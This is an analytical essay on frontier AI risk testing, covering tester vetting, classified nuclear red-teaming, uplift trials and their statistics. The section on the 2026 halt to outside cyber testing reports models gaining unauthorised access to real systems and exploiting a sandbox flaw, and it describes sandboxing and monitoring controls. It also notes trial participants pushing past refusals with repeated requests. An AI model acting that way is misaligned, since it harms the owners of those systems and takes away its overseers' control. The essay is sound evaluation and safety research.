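Cyber research can have the same requirement. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, requires eligibility for DV for a post that applies AI to offensive security, but deep expertise in machine learning is optional. For another DV post, in its defence and national security programme, the institute asks candidates for their nationality at birth as well as their current one.

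These rules exclude people for reasons unrelated to their scientific expertise. A virologist who moved from Munich to London in 2019 would probably meet the residence rule for SC today, but wouldn't meet the rule for DV until 2029. The same virologist could sign an NDA and join OpenAI's bounty this month.

The higher clearances usually take months, because investigators have to check years of a person's history. Developers often can't wait that long before a release. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had one week to red-team Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September. At that pace, if a clearance took six months, Anthropic would release about three more models before a new recruit could see any classified material. In practice, only people who already hold a clearance can help with an urgent classified test, so a government institute has to recruit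 testers before the models they will test exist.

Waiting for vetting also leaves less time to interpret the results. If getting testers approved takes one week of a two-week window, the team has only one week to run the tests and interpret them. McCaslin and colleagues note that evaluators often work under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. They want developers to state how long evaluators had to interpret results before release.

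The argument for accepting these delays is that a single careless tester can cause a leak, and a leak can't be undone. If each tester independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking something (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 1.2% with 12 testers and about 18% with 200. This is why recruiting widely worries the people responsible for keeping the tests secret, even though it would ease the shortage of specialists.

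It makes sense to match the vetting to the access a tester gets. A biologist who marks answers about a failed PCR experiment hardly needs vetting, while one who spends a week with a helpful-only model probably needs more than an application form. Anderljung and colleagues suggest vetting or accrediting outside testers based on their expertise, their independence and whether they can be trusted not to leak dangerous information. If several developers accepted the same accreditation, a specialist would presumably have to pass only once.

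### Nuclear tests behind closed doors

To test for nuclear weapons risks, Anthropic took its model to people who already had clearance at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Starting in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, NNSA specialists tried to get the model to reveal information that could help someone build a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

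This solved the recruitment problem, since no private company could have assembled such a team. But the testing came too late to affect the decision to release a model. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. The results could still improve safeguards on a model already in use or inform work on the next one.

Sharing the results was also difficult. Anthropic withheld the pilot's findings because they were sensitive. After a year of red teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, which used the list to build a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations.

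Secrecy also complicated testing the classifier, because the NNSA couldn't hand over classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. So Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent the results back for the NNSA to check. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

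These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. The only errors were the 5.2% of weapons prompts that the classifier missed, so if p is the share of prompts about weapons:

1 − 0.052p = 0.962, so p ≈ 0.73

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were about weapons, but such conversations are rare among real users. A low rate of false alarms therefore matters much more in use than in the test. Once deployed, Anthropic's classifier did raise false alarms. It flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, and a second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, had to clear them. Using artificial prompts had avoided the secrecy problem, but they were tidier than real conversations. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), 16 months after the red teaming began.

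Relying on cleared government specialists also exposes testing to political disputes. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, March 2026) reported that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow the military unrestricted use of its models. The Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company. A developer in a dispute with a labour platform can switch to another, but only the government can authorise people to see classified nuclear information.

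### The 2026 halt to outside cyber testing

Vetting testers does not guarantee that a test is safe. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities, and they had mistakenly been left connected to the internet in an outside company's test environment. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, in a test where the institute had deliberately connected it. Background checks on the testers would not have prevented any of these incidents.

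Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company responded by pausing outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly pausing its own. By 31 August both had resumed, and Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. This amounts to vetting the test set-up as well as the tester.

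By default, the model must now run in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no outside connection except to the model's own servers. Testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends doing this at length beforehand, because some evaluations involve thousands of runs.

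Testers should also confirm that every challenge is solvable, since models often look for another way to finish an impossible one. The prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed, and give limits as instructions. For example, it should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the model finds a connection. During the test, a monitoring program should track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, stop any run that goes out of bounds and alert a person.

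Much of this preparation needs someone who understands computer intrusion, and it must be done before the evaluation produces any results. A large testing organisation can reuse its sandbox for the next model, but a small team or a lone specialist may find the set-up harder to justify for a week's work. Still, the precautions don't seem excessive. In outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach, though Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

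Anthropic had a good safety reason for the halt, but the episode also shows how much outside testers depend on the developer for access. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that whoever controls access can effectively veto outside scrutiny, and a less scrupulous company could use that veto to avoid an unwelcome result.

### Checking what can't be published

Even when a test goes ahead, secrecy can leave outsiders with little to check. Anthropic says that CAISI spent a week examining whether Opus 4.6 could suggest accurate protocols and useful ideas to biology experts in a national security context, but it doesn't say what CAISI found. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi was frustrated that an earlier Anthropic model report, though 150 pages long, withheld the results of several tests, but he understood why.

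Outsiders without access to a model can do little more than study its documentation. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that system card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. It aims to judge how transparent and verifiable the documents are, and does not test the models directly.

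Testers with access may not be free to discuss what they find. Under the GPT-5.5 bounty's NDA, a biologist who thought OpenAI had underrated a serious flaw couldn't publish the finding. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a developer can prevent anyone from acting on the results if it can stop testers from informing the right people. They want standard contracts that rule out unreasonable NDAs, and legal protection for people who test in good faith.

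AI companies do share some of this material with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, circulates the Virology Capabilities Test among the major developers. Its job advertisement *AI Biosecurity Manager* also describes an agreement under which member companies exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This may keep one company from repeating another's mistakes, but it doesn't help the public check whether a company's safety claim is true.

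McCaslin and colleagues propose that an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, vouch for details a developer withholds. One item in their reporting standard is an example of a test question with the model's answer. If the example is too dangerous to publish, the third party could read it and attest that it resembles the task the developer says it is testing. The developer could use the same arrangement for any other detail it had good reason to withhold.

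The value of such a statement depends on who makes it. The standard covers how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are, so an accurate report of a poor test could still meet it. A third party that wanted to judge the test itself would need its own virologists or chemists, probably with clearance, and would have to recruit them from the same small pool. It would also need some independence from the testing. If UK AISI had helped test a model, it would partly be reviewing its own work when it made a statement about the withheld details.

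## How large and how costly have human uplift trials been?

Published human uplift trials range from ten participants to more than 500. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest, in which novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory at Active Site, an American research nonprofit. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial of similar size on computer intrusion.

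*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a project by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, ran a pilot with ten of its own employees. OpenAI, RAND and Anthropic have had people plan biological tasks with and without an AI model.

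| Trial | Field | Participants | Main result | Time and cost, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory biology | 153 novices | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | 156 hours each; $1.9 million |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Computer intrusion | 157 novices and technical people | Mostly insignificant uplift on three attack chains | September 2025 to January 2026 |
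| Zhang and colleagues | Biology on a computer | Two groups of novices, 10 and 47 | Accuracy over 17% with AI, about 5% without | Up to 13 hours a task |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | Laboratory biology | 10 novices | 4 of 5 finished with AI, 3 of 5 without | Three days an attempt; cost not published |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Biological planning | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Small gains, not significant | – |
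| RAND, 2024 | Biological planning | 36 people, from novices to experts | No significant difference | – |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Biological planning | 33 biologists with doctorates | Average score 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without | – |

### Active Site's laboratory trial

By early 2025, a leading OpenAI model had outscored 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Active Site wanted to know whether a beginner could use that kind of help to make experiments work.

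From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 sessions of four hours each. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biology or a related science. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and 76 to a control group.

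Everyone had the same five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The main outcome was whether a person completed the middle three, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave participants goals and safety training, but participants had to find their own instructions and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

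The control arm could search the web, watch videos, and read journals and forums, but couldn't post questions. Active Site blocked AI models, email and messaging apps. The other arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants in both arms took a four-hour course in using AI models before they were randomly assigned.

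Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Each participant labelled samples with a secret code. Two couriers, who knew which group each participant was in but had no part in the assessment, collected the samples, and staff tested samples from both groups together. Instruments measured most of the results, such as how many cells were alive or whether a piece of DNA had the right sequence. Assessors therefore had little chance to favour one group. The arrangement needs extra staff, because couriers who know the groups can't help with the assessment or analysis.

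Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. The completion rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, an uplift ratio of about 0.79, so the group with models did slightly worse. With so few successes, a chance difference in one or two people's results could have reversed the order. The result surprised most of the 77 forecasters and specialists whose predictions Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

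The models seemed to help with parts of the work, as the group that had them did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% of that group succeeded, against 55% of the group without models, and did so about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one significant result is weak evidence. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that a model makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

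The effect may have been small partly because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials. People with a model first requested materials sooner than the control arm did, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Many also made limited use of the models. For example, 40% never uploaded a photograph, though one might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

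### Where the $1.9 million went

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, gives its cost as $1.9 million in his essay for METR. Dividing this by the number of participants and by their scheduled hours gives:

$1,900,000 / 153 ≈ $12,400 per participant

153 × 39 sessions × 4 hours = 23,868 participant-hours

$1,900,000 / 23,868 ≈ $80 per scheduled participant-hour

Participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, so each hour a participant attended cost about $84. That is more than the $65 to $70 an hour that contract platforms offer biologists with doctorates for safety review, although the novices received only part of the $84.

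Participants got an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the trial. Active Site's later offers are the best guide to the amounts. For a round from June to August 2026, Active Site's *Research Protocol Technician* advertised $26.25 an hour plus a bonus of $230 to $2,400. Active Site kept those terms for the 40-day round that began on 24 September, so someone who attends every session of that round will earn $4,200 in wages.

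If Active Site paid the same rates in 2025, wages for all the scheduled hours would have come to about $627,000. Bonuses would have added between $35,000 and $367,000, depending on how many people earned the full amount. Wages and bonuses together would then make up between a third and a half of the total cost.

Staff were probably the other large expense. At an assumed $150,000 a person, including taxes and benefits, a year's work by the team of four would cost $600,000, and the trial took them more than a year. Subtracting that $600,000 and the participants' pay leaves roughly $300,000 to $640,000 for everything else. Active Site had to provide two separate working areas, laboratory equipment and supplies, laptops and phones for the participants, daily DNA sequencing and safety officers. It also needed approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee.

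Another organisation might have to pay more for the same trial. Hong and colleagues thank a property company, equipment suppliers, a sequencing firm and recruitment companies for their contributions, but don't say which were gifts or discounts. The trial also had a ten-member advisory board, and specialists from SecureBio, RAND and several AI companies helped design and run it. If their employers paid for that time, the $1.9 million leaves out some of the most expensive labour.

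Finding a task of the right difficulty can also be expensive, and this work comes before the main trial starts paying participants. The Los Alamos pilot used a procedure that most of the control group completed, which left little room for a model to help. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests that finding a task that is both realistic and hard enough would take an "immense investment" in testing candidate tasks on volunteers. Active Site's tasks were harder than its pilots and expert advisers had suggested.

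### What would a different trial cost?

Righetti argues that most of the costs are fixed, and that adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are there. This is true if the same people are given one more model, as Active Site did when OpenAI released GPT-5 during its trial. But this design can't separate the new model's effect from that of the older ones.

Active Site would need another group of participants to measure the new model separately. Paying 77 more people at its 2026 rates would cost about $333,000 to $500,000, excluding laboratory supplies. The costs of design and approvals are largely fixed, but total pay for participants rises with each comparison added to the trial.

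Paying specialist biologists $70 an hour for the same 23,868 hours would cost about $1.67 million, a little over $1 million more than paying novices at the 2026 rate. The whole trial might then cost about $2.9 million, if enough biologists agreed to spend eight weeks on it. No published laboratory trial seems to have used specialists as subjects.

People with some training are much cheaper. Active Site's *Molecular Biology Associate*, a listing for autumn 2026, offers $30 an hour and a $2,000 performance bonus to people with at least three months of project experience in the relevant techniques. The hourly rate is only $3.75 more than a novice gets. The associates will work with AI tools such as Claude Code for 12 or 16 weeks. The listing doesn't mention a control arm, so this may not be an uplift trial. But the pay suggests that a trial with biology students who have laboratory experience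 would not cost much more in wages than one with novices.

The nonprofit offered similar pay under its former name, Panoplia Laboratories. Its job advert, *Molecular Biology Technician*, offered $30 an hour for six weeks of gene assembly, plus a $1,000 bonus conditional on success. The bonus gives people a reason to keep trying but may also attract those who expect to succeed.

Remote trials can be far cheaper because they are short. Mercor's *STEM Uplift Trials ($40/h)* recruited science and engineering graduates for a study by an unnamed AI developer. It paid $40 an hour for 16 hours over two days, or $640 a person. Paying 150 people at that rate would cost $96,000. Mercor required proof of citizenship in a Five Eyes country and excluded anyone with a biology degree, a graduate degree or laboratory experience. The narrow criteria and short notice may explain why it paid novices more per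 hour than Active Site does.

Mercor's participants had to submit written protocols, which someone has to grade. If two specialists each spent an hour on every one of 150 protocols at $70 an hour, grading would cost another $21,000. Active Site spent far more on participants and equipment, but used instruments to assess most of its results. A laboratory trial therefore needs less specialist grading per participant, though it costs much more overall.

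### RAND's cyber trial

UK AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked steps that make up a complete attack. The challenges covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Only half the participants could use AI tools, and RAND compared novices with people who had a technical background.

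The estimates of uplift for complete attacks were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but this difference wasn't significant either.

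AI helped novices mostly at the beginning. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. This resembles Active Site's trial, where people with AI models got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 recorded steps but were no more likely to finish the core tasks. Recording only complete successes would have missed most of the benefit in both trials.

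Unlike Active Site's participants, RAND's faced safeguards. Of the about 78 people with AI access, half (roughly 39) met a refusal, and 40% of those (roughly 16) needed three or more follow-up requests. The RAND trial is therefore better evidence of what an attacker could get from a model as released, while Active Site's is better evidence of what the models could do if their safeguards failed.

A cyber trial probably costs less per hour to run than a laboratory trial. It needs computers and practice targets but no biosafety officers or living cells, and software can check whether an attack worked. Specialists would spend more of their time building the attack chains. If nearly everyone fails a chain, the organisers still pay for the participants' time but learn little about the difference between the groups.

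### Smaller trials

In the Los Alamos pilot, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each attempt took about three days. Three people in the AI group and one in the control group finished on their first attempt. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group and three in the control group had finished, but a laboratory test found the protein for only three of the four and two of the three.

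An expert helped anyone who got stuck, so the results don't show what the participants could have done alone. The AI group also complained that the model's long answers slowed them down. A small pilot like this one can still help find problems before a larger trial. In earlier sessions with a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, the model kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

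Zhang and colleagues ran two trials. In the first, ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered biology questions over two months, switching between working with and without models. In the second, 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding and design tasks, either with models or without. Multiplying each task's time limit by its number of participants gives a maximum of about 1,240 participant-hours across all tasks, roughly a twentieth of Active Site's total. Even at Mercor's rate of $40 an hour, wages would have come to no more than $50,000.

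Novices with models answered just over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the control group, making them roughly three and a half times as accurate. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 0.277 with models and 0.051 without.

The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on at least some of the same tests. Some of the novices' advantage may come from the extra time.

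Models provided no benefit on the long virology design task, where the control group scored 0.582 and the group with models scored 0.534. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because every participant received the key research paper and so did not have to search for it. If they are right, small choices in task design can eliminate uplift.

Specialists have mostly taken part in planning exercises. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, a model raised the accuracy of plans by 0.88 points out of ten for 50 biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 for 50 students. Neither gain was statistically significant. In a RAND study published the same year by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest, 36 people with different levels of experience planned biological attacks. Their scores were slightly higher with one model and slightly lower with another. They used public versions of the models, which refused some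 requests, whereas OpenAI's participants used a research version with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic's more recent trials found more uplift among specialists. It reported in 2025 that biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In its 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, which had 33 participants, those with the model reportedly averaged 0.64 and those without it 0.37, a ratio of about 1.7. Even the best plans were not fully workable. These figures suggest that newer models help specialists too, at least in written work, although the ratios can't be compared directly because the trials used different tasks.

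Small trials can still influence how a developer releases a model. Zhang and colleagues describe the samples in earlier uplift studies as extremely small, citing eight to ten participants as an example. They also note that an Anthropic trial with novices contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. A developer that needs an answer before a release may have to rely on the evidence it can gather in time.

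### What about chemistry?

Chemistry seems to have had much less attention than biology. The main exception is Amazon's trial, which was also the largest, with 527 novices. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as serious only if it helps towards a weapon that could cause at least 100 casualties and does so fairly regularly for different users. The novices only wrote plans, so the trial cannot show whether any of them could have carried one out.

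A laboratory trial in chemistry would be a natural next step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists chemical synthesis among the possible extensions of its method, along with trials of doctoral students and of specialised biology software. A chemistry trial would need its own harmless substitute tasks and safety rules, so researchers would have to redo much of the design work.

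### Is the shortage one of staff or money?

Righetti thinks trials lack good operations staff rather than money, and would like AI companies and governments to work together to build teams that run one trial after another.

For a large AI company, $1.9 million is not much, less than Handshake pays its contractors on an average day. Two such trials a year would cost $3.8 million, and companies could share the cost. Active Site's funding came from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

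The trial also shows why good operations staff matter. On the second day, so few participants had passed the first task that Active Site had to add a lower standard to let people move on. After the trial, it lowered the standard for producing the virus, because participants had received too little DNA to make the original target realistic. It did this before any of the analysts knew which group was which, so the change couldn't favour either arm. If the team had noticed the problem only after seeing the results, any change would have looked suspicious.

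Active Site's later rounds are perhaps the best evidence for Righetti's view. The first trial took more than a year to organise. In 2026 the nonprofit scheduled an eight-week round that ended on 21 August and another that began on 24 September, less than five weeks later. The autumn round appears smaller, with each participant working alongside about 40 others, and results from the summer round don't seem to be public yet. Still, a team that has already designed the tasks and set up the laboratory can evidently start another trial much sooner than a new team could.

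However, Righetti has an interest in presenting staff as the main need, because he worked on the trial and uses the essay to encourage people to apply for jobs at Active Site. He gives no figures for unfilled posts or rejected applicants. Staffing also depends partly on money, since higher salaries would presumably attract some capable people from pharmaceutical companies or clinical research. And a cost of $1.9 million is a serious obstacle for a university group or a small nonprofit, even if it is a small sum for an AI developer.

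Cost also matters more if trials have to be frequent. Gupta and colleagues note that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has stressed that frequent human red teaming takes many resources, and uplift trials are larger still. Righetti's claim seems right for an occasional trial with novices funded by the AI industry, but less so for trials with specialists, because their wages are much higher.

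### Trials take longer than releases

Even a well-staffed trial takes too long to inform most release decisions. Active Site's first session was on 26 June 2025 and its results came out on 18 February 2026, almost eight months later, but a company often has only days or weeks to decide. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* concludes that trials like the Los Alamos one are not viable for every new model. It also rejects using one trial as a permanent baseline, because models and the ways people use them change quickly.

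The models can also change during a trial. Four new leading models came out during Active Site's trial. Participants got GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 only on day 35. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 arrived about halfway through and only 11% of participants used it. Organisers have to choose between keeping the models fixed, which makes the results out of date sooner, and adding new ones, which makes it harder to say which model they measured.

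The results of RAND's cyber trial became outdated especially fast. RAND published them on 28 May 2026, and four weeks later *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI available by April had made offensive skills much more widely available than the 2025 models had. Anyone who relied on RAND's trial alone would have underestimated what a novice could already do when it was published.

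In his essay for METR, Righetti proposes holding trials twice a year, separately from individual releases, with each trial covering several models. Companies would keep using quick automated tests for each release, and the trials would show how far those tests can be trusted. If the evidence had to be constantly up to date, a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models came out. That would suit a permanent team like Active Site's, but the laboratory and the participants' wages would become a standing expense.

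He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Filters for dangerous requests probably take months to develop, so a company that waited for a bad result would have to delay its next release or go ahead without adequate protection.

The plan depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model on a company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards the same day. Righetti accepts that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case, provided misuse is unlikely. He doesn't accept this for models that people can download, such as Meta's Code World Model, because the developer can't take them back. A trial of such a model would have to finish before the release to make a difference.

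## What can be concluded from so few participants?

Only nine of the 153 people in Active Site's laboratory trial finished the core tasks. How much a developer can learn from such a result depends largely on the trial's statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. A trial with 80% power has a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect of that size.

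### How Active Site's trial lost its power

Hong and colleagues planned the trial with simulations of how often people would succeed. For the control arm, they assumed success rates of 53% at growing cells, 58.5% at assembling DNA and 42% at producing the virus. The main outcome required all three. If success at one task had no bearing on success at another, the combined rate would be:

0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42 ≈ 0.13

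They assumed that people who did well with cells would also tend to do well with the virus, which raised the rate to 18.8%. They assumed a rate of 40.4% for the group with AI. A trial needs about 75 people per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting a gap that wide with a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. Active Site had 76 people in one arm and 77 in the other.

Small planning errors compound when an outcome requires several successes. If three independent tasks each had a 40% success rate, the combined rate would be 6.4%, close to the control arm's 6.6%. The planners had also expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, but the models often suggested the wrong sequences for that task.

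Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. In the control arm, five people succeeded and 71 did not, so the odds were 5/71, or about 0.07. An odds ratio of 2 would double the odds to 0.14, a success rate of about 12%. The trial had roughly 36% power to detect an effect of that size, so a trial like this would miss a real doubling of the odds almost two times in three. An odds ratio of 3 would mean a success rate of about 17%, and the trial had roughly 73% power to detect that.

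The planners assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the other arm would finish, which is an odds ratio of about 2.9. The trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting an effect that size if the control arm had finished at the assumed rate, but only one in 15 of that arm finished, so the chance was much lower. Even a trial of 153 people provides little information when so few of them succeed.

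### What the forecasters expected

Outsiders were also too optimistic. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the result. Their forecasts came to 12% without AI and 27% with it. If they had been right, the trial would still have had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference.

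The forecast of 12% for the control group's success rate was reasonable. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and for the control group it runs from about 3% to 15%. For the AI group it runs from about 2% to 13%, well below the forecast of 27%. The forecasters' clearest mistake was therefore to overestimate how well people would do with the models. Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters also tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments. An organiser who relies on such forecasts without adjusting them will probably recruit too few people.

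### How many people would have been enough?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether AI doubles the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which looks for a difference in either direction and raises a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no effect. The 0.84 is for 80% power. With the numbers filled in:

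n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 317

That is 634 people in total, more than four times as many as took part. A one-sided test like Active Site's would need about 250 people per arm, but it can't show that a model makes people perform worse.

At the first trial's average of $12,400 a participant, 634 people would cost about $7.9 million. That estimate is too high because many of the costs are fixed. Paying the 481 extra people at Active Site's 2026 rates would cost between $2.1 million and $3.1 million, which brings the total to between $4 million and $5 million when added to the original $1.9 million. Supplies and supervision would add to that, and a laboratory with room for 153 people would need more space or about four rounds. The total would probably be between $5 million and $7.9 million.

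A developer that only cares about larger effects needs fewer participants. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, with at least 95% power, and give a fivefold increase as an example. Detecting such an increase, from 6.6% to 33%, would take about 53 people per arm, so Active Site's trial was large enough to do so. But a developer would presumably also want to know if its model doubled the number of people who could make a weapon.

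A fivefold threshold is also unworkable for easier tasks. About 55% of Active Site's control arm grew cells successfully, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8.

### Samples of specialists

Trials with specialists usually score written plans, so they compare average scores instead of success rates. Researchers often divide the gap between the two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The result is called a standardised difference. If the standard deviation is 15 marks, a gap of 15 marks is a standardised difference of 1.

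With n people per arm, the smallest difference that a two-sided 5% test can detect with 80% power is approximately:

d = 2.80 × √(2/n)

| People per arm | Smallest detectable difference | Share of the control arm that the average person with AI would outscore |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4 | 92% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 84% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 79% |
| 63 | 0.5 | 69% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The approximation also makes very small trials look slightly better than they are, and a more exact figure for eight people per arm is about 1.5.

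Real trials have been this small. Vaccaro and colleagues list one Anthropic trial with eight people per arm, another with ten, and OpenAI's 2024 trial with 25. Anthropic's 2026 trial had 33 biologists, which would be 16 or 17 per arm if they were split evenly. In RAND's 2024 study, people worked in teams, so the sample size is 15 teams, with four to six teams per arm. With five teams per arm, a study could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations or more.

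With 25 people per arm, OpenAI's trial had 80% power to detect the biologists' gain of 0.88 points out of ten only if the standard deviation of scores was about 1.1 points or less. Scores among biologists from different fields may well vary more than that.

Small trials can also mislead when they do find an effect. With eight people per arm, the observed difference must be about 1.0 to count as significant. If the true difference is 0.5, every significant result in AI's favour will be at least roughly double that. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that when researchers repeat social and behavioural studies, the effects are typically less than half the original size, and it therefore advises caution about any single study. A striking result from a handful of biologists deserves more caution than most.

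Detecting a difference of 0.5 would take 126 specialists. Their wages would come to only about $141,000 for a 16-hour exercise at $70 an hour. But at the interview study's 14% response rate, the organisers would have to invite 900 qualified people.

### Many answers from few people

When specialists are scarce, giving each one more questions helps less than it might seem, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Someone who knows a lot about viruses will do well on many virology questions, so their fiftieth answer adds little information to the first 49.

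Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per person and ρ (rho) is the within-person correlation. If ρ is 0, answers from the same person are no more alike than answers from different people, and if it is 1, a person's later answers add no information to the first. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

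Suppose ten people answer 50 questions each and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 500 answers are equivalent to about 85 independent ones. Giving everyone 100 questions would raise this only to about 92, and no number of questions could raise it above 100. Fifty people answering ten questions each would also produce 500 answers, but these would be equivalent to about 263 independent ones.

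The trial by Zhang and colleagues also collected many answers from few people, with ten novices giving roughly 390 answers to the short question sets. Treating all of these answers as independent could make the result look more certain than it was. To compare how people wrote their answers with and without AI, the team used statistical models that allow for differences between participants. These models still can't show how someone from a different background would have used the AI.

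### When is "no significant difference" reassuring?

A result that isn't statistically significant is compatible with no effect, but it may be just as compatible with a dangerous one. In the results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people using Claude Sonnet 4 to draft plans for acquiring bioweapons scored 1.7 times as high as people without it. The difference was not significant, but that isn't evidence that the model gave no help.

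Active Site's uplift ratio of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a doubling but not with a fivefold increase.

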